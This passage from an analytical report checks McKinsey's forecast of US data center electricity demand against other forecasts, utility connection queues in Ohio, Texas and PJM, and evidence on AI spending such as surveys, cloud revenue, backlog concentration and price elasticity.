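The conversions are rough. BloombergNEF expects data centers to use about 12 percent of US electricity in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). That would be 660 TWh instead of 742 if national use is about 5,500 TWh, the total that the Berkeley Lab percentages are based on. The 148 GW of grid connections looks high beside 649 TWh because Smith and colleagues assume that data centers use only half of the capacity they request.

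Data centers' share of growth in EPRI's forecast is also approximate. EPRI expects total US demand to grow by 2 to 3.6 percent a year, which adds about 520 to 970 TWh between 2024 and 2030. Data centers would account for about 195 to 605 TWh of that. But EPRI's percentages for data centers' share of demand in 2030 imply a smaller national total, which would make their share of the growth larger.

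### Why 75 percent and 55 percent differ

McKinsey attributes 75 percent of the growth in power demand to data centers, and the utilities attribute 55 percent. The gap comes mainly from how much growth each expects from other customers. In the utilities' forecasts, those customers add 76 GW by 2030. If data centers added McKinsey's 120 GW instead of the utilities' 90 GW, the data center share would rise only from about 54 to 61 percent. For it to reach 75 percent, other customers could add only 40 GW.

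The comparison isn't exact, because McKinsey's share covers ten years and may refer to energy, while the utilities' share covers five years of growth in peak demand. Data centers' share of growth is also unusually sensitive to the national total. Smith and colleagues get 33 percent by comparing their data center forecast with a national forecast from NERC, the organization that oversees grid reliability. NERC draws on utilities' own forecasts, so if utilities expect more growth from data centers than the laboratory does, the difference is counted as growth from other customers. If Smith and colleagues had used national growth of 2 percent a year, close to the IEA's figure, the same data centers would have accounted for nearly 90 percent of it.

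The NERC comparison implies that customers other than data centers will add about 154 TWh a year. If McKinsey's 75 percent refers to energy, it would leave 46 TWh for those customers, less than a third as much. The IEA's figures leave a similarly small amount. So a power company can't safely combine McKinsey's forecast for data centers with the utilities' forecast for everyone else.

Near-term forecasts are more consistent with the lower national totals. EIA expects US electricity use to grow by 2.2 percent in 2026 and 1.6 percent in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). The utilities' forecasts average 5.7 percent a year through 2030. If McKinsey's IT load grew at a steady 27 percent a year, data centers would add roughly 70 to 80 TWh in 2027, but EIA expects only about 70 TWh of growth from all customers, including faster growth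 in industry. Unless EIA's forecast is too low, more of McKinsey's growth has to come in the last years before 2030.

### How much of the disagreement is real?

Forecasters disagree widely even about data center power demand in 2025. McKinsey's figures imply 37 GW, BloombergNEF counts 47 GW, and S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reports 64.4 GW. Much of the gap comes from different definitions, since McKinsey's figure is IT load, while S&P Global counts grid power and includes cryptocurrency mining. Some of it comes from uncertainty about how many data centers are running.

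S&P Global expects more than 180 GW in 2030, according to Utility Dive, at least 62 GW above BloombergNEF's forecast. About four-fifths of that 62 GW gap comes from the forecasts' different starting points. S&P Global's forecast implies growth of about 23 percent a year. If BloombergNEF's 47 GW grew at the same rate, it would reach about 131 GW, only 13 GW above BloombergNEF's own forecast.

McKinsey and BloombergNEF forecast similar totals, 121 GW and 118 GW, but from different starting points and with different growth rates. McKinsey's growth rate is 27 percent, compared with about 20 percent for BloombergNEF and about 22 percent for the laboratory. At McKinsey's rate, BloombergNEF's starting 47 GW would reach about 155 GW. That is about 37 GW above BloombergNEF's own forecast, a better measure of their disagreement than the 3 GW between the two totals. Bank of America's analysts are also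 at the high end, expecting data centers to add about 125 GW of demand over five years, close to McKinsey's 120 GW.

The gap is much wider after 2030. McKinsey's sevenfold growth would bring IT load to about 256 GW in 2035, while BloombergNEF expects capacity to grow about fourfold, to 194 GW. If McKinsey's 75 percent is a share of energy, data centers would use about 27 percent of US electricity by then. BloombergNEF's figure is about 20 percent, according to Latitude Media. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) projects 12 percent of generation, or 18 percent in a high-growth case. In EPRI's medium projection, electric vehicles use more electricity than data centers by 2036, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Harnessing Large Load Growth*, which would leave far more growth to other customers than McKinsey's 75 percent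 does.

The forecasts that agree are also less independent than their different methods suggest, because a hyperscaler's decision to spend more can add a project to BloombergNEF's list, chips to the laboratory's shipment data and a request to a utility's forecast. EPRI varies how many projects developers finish, and Smith and colleagues leave out major changes in market conditions. Neither tests for a lack of paying customers, and McKinsey's scenarios don't either.

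## How much of the planned data center capacity will be built?

Developers have asked to connect far more data centers than any forecaster expects them to build. McKinsey puts the queue of large-load connection requests at nine times the new demand in its middle scenario for 2030, excluding projects that won't use the grid. It gives that demand as 84 GW of IT load and as 120 GW of total power, so "nine times" could refer to either.

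| | If measured as IT load | If measured as total power demand |
|---|---|---|
| New demand by 2030 | 84 GW | 120 GW |
| Contracted and high-confidence projects (2 times) | 168 GW | 240 GW |
| All requests (9 times) | 756 GW | 1,080 GW |

The right-hand column is probably the one to use, because developers ask utilities for all the power a site needs. On that measure, they have requested more power than the country uses at its peak. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025) describes utilities' forecast growth of 166 GW as a 20 percent increase, which implies a peak of about 830 GW in 2025.

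The 240 GW of firmer projects is also surprisingly large. Building it would take ten years at the 24 GW a year that McKinsey's forecast implies, yet McKinsey says it expects high-confidence projects to move forward within 12 months. Some of the excess may be harmless. A contract can cover power that a campus will need only after 2030, and data centers may use only half of the capacity they request, as Smith and colleagues assume. If McKinsey compared requested capacity with the power that data centers will draw, that difference alone could explain a twofold gap, but not a ninefold one.

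### How a queue swells

Suppose a company wants one 0.5 GW campus and doesn't know which utility can supply it first. It applies to four utilities, which adds 2 GW to their queues. Three developers who hope to sell the company a site then apply for 0.5 GW each. The queues now hold 3.5 GW of requests for one 0.5 GW campus. McKinsey says most projects are good-faith efforts, even when the developer has no tenant yet. But each utility sees only its own applicants, so it can't easily tell that the seven requests will produce one campus.

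Applying for a grid connection is also very cheap. AEP Ohio, the largest utility in Ohio, charges between $10,000 and $100,000 for the study a data center needs, according to JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge*. A gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $42 billion, based on McKinsey's 2025 figures. If a developer could sell a site with a grid connection for a profit of $10 million, a 1 percent chance of success would be worth a $100,000 fee. A longer queue makes an early place more valuable, which gives developers a reason to apply before they have chosen a site.

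Requests for data centers that are never built still slow down real projects. McKinsey warns that they disrupt orders for electrical equipment and strain the engineering firms that build power projects. Utility planners also have to study these requests.

### What happened in Ohio

The best evidence on how much of the requested capacity is real comes from AEP Ohio, because the utility made it expensive to request power. In the summer of 2025, it had requests from 50 customers for 30 GW, about three times New York City's peak demand, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. The utility was so overwhelmed that it had stopped taking on new data centers in central Ohio.

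On July 9, 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio ordered AEP Ohio to create a separate tariff for data centers (PUCO, 2025). It also told the utility to lift the moratorium once the tariff was in place, according to WYSU's *AEP Ohio to adopt separate rates for data centers* (2025). An online cost guide, *AEP Ohio Data Center Tariff*, gives the tariff's effective date as July 23.

The tariff covers new data centers and expansions larger than 25 megawatts. The law firm Vorys explains that a customer gets up to four years to increase its power use and then commits to at least eight more years. The minimum charge can reach 85 percent of contracted capacity, compared with 65 percent under the old terms. A data center that signed up for 1,000 megawatts and used only 300 could therefore pay for 850. A customer that leaves early owes three years of minimum charges. Customers without very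 strong credit must also post collateral equal to half of their minimum charges, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

Customers already in the queue had 45 days to request a study and pay the fee, or they risked losing their place. AEP Ohio studied the remaining projects in groups and offered contracts. Within a year, requests had fallen 81 percent, from 30 GW to 5.64 GW.

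Zach Miller, who manages data center connections at AEP Ohio, credits the rules with separating real projects from "tire kickers". That is plausible for customers who left at the first step, since a company with a site and a tenant would be unlikely to abandon them over a $100,000 fee. But the contracts cost enough to deter a serious builder. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the settlement behind the tariff, according to *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) by the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's advocate for household customers. A count of how many customers left at each step would largely settle whether Miller is right.

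Some of the missing projects may have gone elsewhere. *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), from the free-market Buckeye Institute, argues that the tariff risks driving data centers to other states. They may not need to leave Ohio, since the cost guide notes that Duke Energy's territory around Cincinnati is exempt. But a request that moved can also have been speculative. If a developer applied in Ohio, Indiana and Texas for the same project and then built it in Texas, the Ohio request was a duplicate, and losing it did not reduce the capacity built nationally.

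Much of the 30 GW was probably never going to be built in Ohio. For the demand forecast it prepared for the regional grid operator, AEP, the utility's parent company, started with about 35 GW of Ohio requests and kept only those from customers who controlled their land and were ready to sign. It then reduced the remaining total to reflect the minimum payments in force at the time.

The regulator was less skeptical, citing 30,000 megawatts of potential demand when it rejected challenges to the tariff, according to News From The States. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association has appealed to the state's supreme court, arguing that AEP never gave concrete evidence for the figure, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). If the manufacturers are right, the 81 percent drop mostly reflects how inflated the list was, and the tariff drove away few real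 projects.

The Ohio numbers also fit McKinsey's national ones quite well. AEP Ohio kept 19 percent of its requests, while McKinsey counts about 22 percent of the national queue as contracted or high-confidence. The Buckeye Institute says signed agreements could take Ohio's data center demand from 0.6 GW to as much as 3.7 GW by 2030. That increase is about a tenth of the original 30 GW, close to the one-ninth that McKinsey's forecast implies. One utility can't confirm a national forecast, and the Ohio figures may not all cover the same area, but they make a nine-to-one ratio more plausible.

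### Texas tries to find out what is real

The queue in Texas has grown much faster than Ohio's shrank. Requests to ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) reported that a batch of requests from one utility, Oncor, pushed the total past 410 GW in spring 2026. By August the total was about 474 GW, roughly 90 percent of it for data centers, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026). ERCOT's record peak demand is 85.5 GW.

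Most of these projects have barely started. The table shows the queue in April 2026, using figures from Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

| Stage | Capacity | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 GW | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22 GW | 5% |
| Approved to connect, not yet operating | 3.2 GW | 0.7% |
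| Operating | 5.9 GW | 1.3% |

According to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026), forecasts based on this queue imply that Texas must more than quadruple its energy production in six years, but ERCOT says the flood of data center requests has made them wrong.

Texas lawmakers responded in 2025 with Senate Bill 6, a law on connecting large electricity users to the grid. AEP Texas, a sister company of AEP Ohio, applies it by asking customers for proof that they can pay and that they control the site. Customers must also pay for a study and fund construction up front. They must disclose their plans for generating power and any overlapping requests, so that duplicates can be identified.

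Even so, AEP Texas reports 41 GW of contracted additions through 2030 that comply with the law, 88 percent of it from data centers and cryptocurrency miners. That is nearly half of ERCOT's record peak demand and about a third of the 120 GW that McKinsey expects for the whole country. Developers may prefer Texas to Ohio, but the tests AEP Texas lists are also easier to pass. A developer in Texas has to show that it is ready to build, while one in Ohio has to commit to paying for power for up to 12 years. The 41 GW therefore seems a weaker guide to what will open than Ohio's 5.64 GW.

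ERCOT's next filter is Batch Zero, a one-time study of projects of 75 megawatts or more that meet its entry conditions. ERCOT used to study such projects one at a time. Studying them together lets it work out how much new demand each part of the grid can carry when many projects need the same lines. Texas's utility commission approved the rules on June 18, 2026, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026).

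Less than seven weeks later, on August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the process. ERCOT paused the study and stopped giving large data centers approval to switch on. In slides for the utility commission, ERCOT (2026) listed 17 large projects that had completed every step except that approval. Their demand would reach 6.6 GW over five years, more than the demand of all the large loads operating in April. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) points out that the order is not a moratorium on development, but the difference is small for a finished data center waiting for power. Patel's *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026) reports BloombergNEF's estimate that the audit could delay 49.8 GW and cost projects up to $15 billion.

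The audit is a better test of how much will be built than the queue is. Developers had supported many of their claims, such as having ordered equipment with long delivery times or having a customer for the site, with only a signed declaration. ERCOT can now ask for the purchase orders and contracts, inspect some sites, and disqualify projects that fail the audit or don't reply.

Early signs are mixed. ERCOT found only about 18 percent of the first 290 technical models acceptable on first review, but developers could correct the rest, and a poor model may just reflect unfamiliar rules. In September, ERCOT told utilities which projects it had conditionally accepted, but its notice, *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026), gives no total in gigawatts. The audit report is due on December 10, though state environmental regulators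 had already resumed reviewing data center permits in November, according to *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026). ERCOT expects to miss the April 2027 deadline for its grid study.

### PJM's smaller correction

PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from the mid-Atlantic to the Midwest, has also begun to discount requests. In January 2026, it cut its forecast of peak demand in summer 2027 from about 164 GW to about 160 GW, according to Bloomberg's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026). Some of the projects in the earlier forecast, including data centers, had no firm commitment for electric service or construction.

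A cut of 2 percent is small, but it applied to a summer only about 18 months away. A large data center due to open by then should already have had firm plans. If the forecast still included doubtful projects at such short range, forecasts for 2030 probably include more of them.

Even after the cut, PJM expected peak demand to grow 17 percent by 2030, mostly because of data centers. Its latest auction for generating capacity had fallen 6 GW short of the required reserves, and Sean Kelly, who runs the forecasting company Amperon, estimated that PJM would still be 2 GW short after the revision. These figures support McKinsey's view that an inflated queue and a real shortage can exist at the same time.

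### What holds up real projects

A project that has a site, a tenant and money can still open late if its grid connection, electrical equipment or chips are delayed. McKinsey says that connection requests often outpace the supply of chips, and that equipment shortages in Texas are delaying both power lines and power plants. A company that rents its data centers also depends on the builder's schedule, which is a risk because BloombergNEF traced many of the largest projects to first-time builders.

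*A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports that Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50 to 60 percent of data center projects to take longer than the one to two years developers are counting on. If half of the capacity in McKinsey's forecast came a year late, the new demand in 2030 would be about 102 GW instead of 120 GW, assuming steady growth. But McKinsey's middle scenario allows for moderate bottlenecks, so its figure may already include some of this delay.

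The grid also imposes technical limits that developers didn't have to consider when data centers were small. If the voltage dips briefly, a data center may disconnect from the grid to protect its computers. This sudden loss of demand can upset the balance between supply and demand, which operators have to keep almost exact. According to Data Center Frontier, ERCOT reported in June that four groups of large users could together drop more than 3.2 GW in a disturbance. ERCOT has proposed stricter tests of how data centers behave when the voltage falls. Such rules could delay well-funded projects as easily as speculative ones.

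Local opposition has become another obstacle, and McKinsey counts 4 GW of projects postponed in the first quarter of 2026. That is a tiny share of the 1,080 GW queue, but it is slightly more than the capacity that would be added each quarter if growth on McKinsey's path were steady (about 3.5 GW, or 14 GW for the year). Most of the postponed projects would have opened in later years, however, and they may still go ahead or move.

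Since then, opposition has spread from individual projects to whole jurisdictions. In July, New York became the first state to pause new hyperscale data centers, according to a headline beside Gearino's *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* (2026). In September, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline on the page of DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Loudoun's decision matters more to the forecasts than New York's because northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers.

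Voters then rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3, Arshad reports. This result probably overstates national opposition, since measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. But a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center that summer found that 61 percent of adults opposed new data centers in their area. These votes and pauses make it harder to believe that the first quarter was the peak, although there is no count of the gigawatts lost to them to compare with McKinsey's 4 GW.

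### Distortion or speculation?

McKinsey concedes that the backlog "could be read as evidence of a demand bubble", but rejects that reading because many of the requests are "speculative and duplicative". Duplicates are a good reason to ignore the size of the backlog, but speculative requests are what one would expect to find in a bubble. A developer who secures land and power without a tenant, hoping to sell both, is betting that sites with power will stay scarce and expensive.

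The firmer projects are stronger evidence of speculation. A contract with minimum payments costs far more than a place in a queue, so duplicates should be rarer among contracted projects. Yet McKinsey forecasts no glut only because it expects about half of the 240 GW to arrive late or never. If shortages of power and equipment are holding those projects back, faster grid connections would increase the risk of overbuilding.

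Speculative requests for grid connections don't necessarily lead to overbuilding. A developer who abandons a request loses a fee and perhaps a land deposit, but leaves no empty building. Losses are larger only if a utility builds for a customer who never comes, or if lenders finance construction before there is a tenant. Ten developers may also be competing for one hyperscaler's campus, which may be full from the day it opens.

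The length of the queue is weak evidence of future AI demand. When a request costs $100,000 and might earn millions, developers will file many of them whether demand is about to triple or stall. Their behavior once waiting becomes expensive is more informative. After AEP Ohio required long commitments and exit fees, about a fifth of the requested capacity remained. That suggests some builders are confident enough to risk their own money, but they could still be wrong about how much their customers will pay for AI.

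## Is demand for AI computing keeping pace with construction?

Spending on AI computing is growing faster than McKinsey expects data centers to grow. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose 48 percent at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, and 103 percent at Google Cloud, while McKinsey forecasts that IT load will grow 27 percent a year. But two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, account for about half of the future revenue that the largest cloud companies have under contract, and both have relied on money from investors as well as customers. McKinsey doesn't discuss this concentration in *Powering AI*. Its case for lasting demand starts with a survey, which is much weaker evidence than the sales figures.

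### What the surveys can show

Every year, McKinsey surveys organizations about their use of AI. For the 2025 edition, Singla and colleagues collected online answers from 1,993 people in 105 countries. The 2026 edition, published on August 25, has 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. In both years, McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP.

| Share of respondents | 2025 | 2026 |
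|---|---|---|
| Organization is scaling AI (among AI users) | 38% | 44% |
| Uses AI in three or more business functions | 51% | 56% |
| Scaling AI agents, large companies | 27% | 40% |
| Scaling AI agents, smaller companies | 22% | 22% |
| Any effect of AI on operating profit | 39% | 37% |
| "High performers" | 6% | 6% |

"Scaling" means extending AI across the organization after experiments and pilots. Agents are AI systems that carry out multistep tasks on their own. High performers are respondents who credit AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit and describe its value as "significant". Only 92 respondents met this definition in 2026.

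*Powering AI* uses the 2025 results and rounds the 38 percent down to "roughly one-third". McKinsey had finished collecting the 2026 answers on June 8, more than seven weeks before the article came out. The newer results would have helped its case on adoption but not on profit. With about 1,500 AI users in the sample, the two-point change in the profit figure is within normal sampling error and is best treated as flat, but the six-point rise in scaling is probably real.

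Neither figure measures how much computing anyone uses. A bank that increases its use of AI tenfold counts as one respondent who is scaling, the same as a small firm that has bought chatbot subscriptions for its staff. Demand for data centers depends on the heaviest users, and a survey that counts organizations can miss most of their growth. The answers are also opinions. Of the 1,490 respondents in 2026 who described their own use of AI at work, 72 percent were executives or senior managers, and some of them presumably approved the spending they were judging.

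The flat profit figure weakens McKinsey's argument less than it appears to, because companies also buy email and office software without being able to trace it to operating profit. Michael Chui, one of the survey's authors, writes that companies increasingly treat chatbots the same way. Eighty percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive. Still, most organizations see no effect on profit from their AI spending, which makes it easier to cut in a bad year.

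About 20 percent of respondents in the McKinsey survey said operating costs had limited their organization's use of AI. High performers were about three times as likely as others to say this about coding agents. This suggests that high performers would use more at a lower price, but also that they are reaching the limit of what they will pay now.

Sixty percent of respondents expect their organizations to spend more on AI in the coming year. That forecast may be too high, because they have overestimated the pace of change before. In 2025, 32 percent expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 percent reported that it had. Some of the new spending comes out of other technology budgets. Nearly a third of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents.

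### Where the 71 percent may come from

McKinsey gives no source for its figure of 71 percent of organizations with negative outcomes, although it footnotes the survey results in the same section of *Powering AI*.

The 71 percent figure may come from a misreading of the 2025 survey. Singla and colleagues asked AI users which of 14 kinds of harm, such as inaccurate output or breaches of privacy, their organizations had experienced in the past year. Fifty-one percent reported at least one. Another 29 percent appear to have chosen "none of the above", which leaves 20 percent who didn't know or said the question didn't apply. Subtracting 29 from 100 gives 71, but that would count this 20 percent as having experienced harm.

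The match could be a coincidence. Either way, neither 71 nor 51 percent is a useful measure of how many AI projects fail, because a company can be counted for a single wrong answer from a chatbot. High performers report more of these problems than other companies, probably because they use AI for more things.

### What buyers are spending

Cloud companies' sales are better evidence of demand, since customers have to pay for what they use. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Azure brought in $33.2 billion in the quarter that ended on September 30. It was the first time Microsoft had published Azure's quarterly revenue. Revenue grew 48 percent, up from 43 percent growth the quarter before.

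Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts that customers still wanted more than the company could supply, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a Chinese financial report. Microsoft has an interest in investors believing this, but Hood also said the company had earned more than it expected per token on its high-quality models. Tokens are the short pieces of text that AI models process, and AI companies usually charge by the token. A company with many idle chips would have to cut its prices, so firm pricing supports the claim of a shortage.

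Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion, and its operating profit tripled from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Customers were therefore not just responding to prices below cost. However, computing probably grew less than revenue, since operating costs rose by only about 70 percent, from $11.5 billion to $19.6 billion.

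Some of Google's growth also came from selling equipment. Sales of complete systems built on TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, were "a meaningful contributor" to the increase, according to Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. A seller can usually book equipment revenue on delivery, while rent for the same chips would arrive over several years. Buyers still need data centers for the equipment, so these sales are also evidence of demand for buildings and power.

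Construction is growing faster than demand. Microsoft's cash capital spending more than doubled over the year, while Azure grew by 48 percent. Customers are using the capacity that exists, and much of the new spending is for capacity that will open later, so the gap is not yet a sign of overbuilding. But Azure's growth will probably have to speed up again to fill the new capacity.

Microsoft's commercial backlog also barely changed in the latest quarter, although it grew 73 percent over the year. Backlog, which cloud companies report as "remaining performance obligations", is revenue that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet earned. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release puts it at $677 billion. *microsoft resells the frontier*, a blog post by the investor Tunguz, puts it at $678 billion three months earlier. New contracts therefore roughly replaced the revenue that Microsoft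 earned during the quarter.

About four-fifths of the annual increase in Microsoft's backlog had arrived by February, when Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported a backlog of $625 billion. If the backlog stays at $677 billion, Microsoft's reported growth rate will fall from 73 percent to about 8 percent next quarter. New commercial orders in the third quarter were 12 percent lower than a year before, which 格隆汇 attributes to one very large Azure order in the earlier period. One quarter is weak evidence, especially when Microsoft is short of capacity to sell. Still, the 73 percent growth mostly reflects contracts signed months ago rather than the current pace of orders.

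### Two customers and half the backlog

*Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion* (Evans, 2026) reports that the combined backlog of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle rose from $1.6 trillion in February to $2.33 trillion in August. In May, OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for more than half of the major cloud providers' total backlog of about $2 trillion, according to MEXC's *Anthropic commits to spending $200 billion on Google’s cloud and chips* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information.

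| Cloud company | Backlog | Share from OpenAI or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (June 2026) | $678 billion | OpenAI, about 32–45% (calculated) |
| Oracle (end of 2025) | about $520 billion | OpenAI, 58% |
| Google (spring 2026) | under $500 billion (implied) | Anthropic, over 40% |
| Amazon (April 2026) | $464 billion, with Anthropic's new order | both together, about half |

These shares add up to roughly $1 trillion, which fits The Information's estimate, but their dates differ and some are better supported than others. The Oracle figure is an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies, reported by the Financial Times and then by Aigazine. The Google figure comes from a single person who told The Information that Anthropic had agreed to spend $200 billion over five years.

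Tunguz reports that nearly half of Microsoft's backlog rests on OpenAI, but also that the backlog grew 25 percent excluding OpenAI. The total backlog was about $368 billion a year earlier. If OpenAI accounted for none of that, other customers' contracts would have grown to $460 billion, leaving $218 billion for OpenAI, or 32 percent of the current backlog. OpenAI's share could be nearly half only if it already had about $70 billion of contracts a year earlier. Advisor Perspectives put the share at 45 percent in February, so it is probably closer to half than to 32 percent.

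Amazon's backlog became concentrated very quickly. Parekh, in the newsletter *AI*, quotes a news report that the backlog rose 49 percent to $364 billion in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI added $100 billion of that, and without its order the backlog would have grown by about 8 percent. In April, Anthropic agreed to rent up to 5 GW of server capacity from Amazon for another $100 billion over ten years.

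That contract shows how little a deal with a large headline number may guarantee. Building 5 GW of AI capacity would cost about $210 billion at the $42 billion per gigawatt implied by McKinsey's 2025 figures. Amazon's own chips may lower that cost, and Anthropic may pay more than the minimum. But $100 billion of rent would cover the full 5 GW only if Amazon could build it for less than half of McKinsey's price.

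Not everyone agrees that the two developers matter this much. Evans dismisses talk of a bubble because each cloud company has a broad range of customers. MZ (2026), who spent nine years at Microsoft signing large Azure commitments, finds it implausible that two AI labs could distort a business as big as cloud computing.

Anthropic's payments quite plausibly account for a large share of Google Cloud's recent growth. Google Cloud's annualized revenue rose by about $62 billion over the past year, from $61 billion to $123 billion. Anthropic's reported commitment to Google averages $40 billion a year, which would equal almost two-thirds of that increase. Anthropic is probably paying less than the average so far, because contracts like these tend to start small and grow, but even half the average rate would equal about a third of the increase.

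Evans is right that the rest of the demand is substantial. Other customers have contracted for about $1 trillion, and their part of Microsoft's backlog grew 25 percent, close to the 27 percent a year that McKinsey expects for IT load. The comparison is rough because Microsoft's backlog includes subscriptions to office software, but it suggests that ordinary cloud customers would still need many new data centers if OpenAI and Anthropic stopped growing. It is unclear whether they would need as many as the companies are now planning.

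McKinsey cites contracts and "investment-grade" operators as signs of durable demand. An operator's credit rating matters to its lenders, but it doesn't make the operator's customers better able to pay. About half of the backlog comes from two young companies with very large commitments.

### How much of it is final demand?

Final demand is spending by people and businesses that use AI for their own purposes. If an insurer pays Anthropic $1 million to process claims and Anthropic pays Google $600,000 for computing, final demand is $1 million. Adding the two companies' revenues would give $1.6 million and count the $600,000 twice.

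Cloud companies' investments in AI developers make demand even harder to judge. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it renting the cloud company's chips. The cloud company then reports $10 billion of revenue, even though no outside customer has paid for anything. It usually records the investment as an asset rather than an expense, so its reported profit rises too. If the developer later attracts enough paying customers, the investment was an ordinary bet on a growing business. If it doesn't, the revenue stops and the investment loses its value.

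Such ties are common. Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Microsoft's earnings release includes a profit figure that excludes gains and losses on its OpenAI stake, but it doesn't similarly adjust Azure's revenue for OpenAI's purchases. Tunguz writes that OpenAI pays for its commitments with money from capital markets, not profits. Because that money comes from many investors, not all of it is circular, but even money from an outside investor such as a pension fund isn't final demand.

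Comparing the developers' sales with their commitments is a useful check. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Expert forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. This is the best evidence that final demand is large and growing, although some customers are startups that depend on investors' money.

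The two companies' commitments of roughly $1 trillion would cost $100 billion a year over ten years or $200 billion a year over five. At July's rate, the ten-year schedule would take all of their revenue, leaving nothing for staff or other costs, and the five-year schedule would require twice that revenue. Given how fast their sales have grown, one or two more doublings are quite possible. Until then, they need investors to cover part of the bill, so a loss of investor confidence could reduce demand for data centers even if AI users kept buying as before.

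AI developers also use some of the computing they buy to train new models. They pay for it before they know what customers will pay for the models, so this spending depends on the developers' expectations and access to funding. A data center fully used for training is therefore not evidence of customer demand for those models.

### Cheaper AI and the growth in use

AI keeps getting cheaper, which could leave data centers empty unless customers use much more of it. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, falls about 13-fold a year. If customers only wanted last year's quality, their use would have to grow 13-fold in a year for their spending to stay level.

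How spending responds to a fall in price depends on the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 1, use grows by the same factor by which the price falls, so total spending stays the same. Above 1, cheaper AI raises total spending, which is the rebound McKinsey expects, and below 1 it lowers spending. The table shows the result if the price falls 13-fold every year.

| Elasticity | Yearly growth in use | Spending after one year | Spending after five years |
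|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10-fold | 23% lower | 72% lower |
| 1.0 | 13-fold | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 17-fold | 29% higher | 3.6 times as high |
| 1.15 | 19-fold | 47% higher | 7 times as high |

McKinsey's forecast that IT load will rise 3.3-fold by 2030 is close to what an elasticity of AI demand of 1.1 would produce, if load follows spending. At 0.9, the industry would have far too many data centers. Nobody can measure this elasticity accurately enough to distinguish 0.9 from 1.1 five years ahead, which is a good reason to doubt that the path to 2030 is "relatively certain".

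The table exaggerates the danger, partly because a fall in price doesn't always mean a fall in power use. Prices can fall because each answer needs less computing, but also because chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits, neither of which by itself reduces the electricity a data center draws. Lovins's estimate that AI's technical efficiency quadruples each year is a better guide to power. At that rate, AI use would have to grow 4-fold a year to keep power demand level and about 5-fold to produce McKinsey's 27 percent growth.

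Customers also move to better models over time. If a company switches to a newer model each year at the same price per token, its bill doesn't fall, no matter how much the price of last year's model drops.

Chui reports in the 2026 survey that the number of tokens companies consume and generate has so far risen faster than the cost per token has fallen. Azure's growth is consistent with this. If all of Azure's revenue came from AI at prices that fell 13-fold, its customers would have needed to buy 19 times as much as a year earlier. The real increase is surely smaller, because Azure sells many other services and customers keep switching to better models, but spending has clearly not shrunk.

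Microsoft also provides a direct example of rebound. Hood said the company's engineers had got more work out of its existing processors and storage, according to 格隆汇. Microsoft used the freed capacity to serve customers of Foundry, its platform for AI models, which increased sales and left no chips idle. Azure's revenue beat forecasts.

That is to be expected during a shortage, when customers are already waiting, but it doesn't show what would happen once supply caught up. Cost limits AI use for 20 percent of survey respondents, which suggests that some demand would remain at lower prices, but the survey doesn't measure how much. For now, the evidence favors McKinsey's view of efficiency over Lovins's, though it all comes from a period when AI computing was scarce.

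### Are the models still improving?

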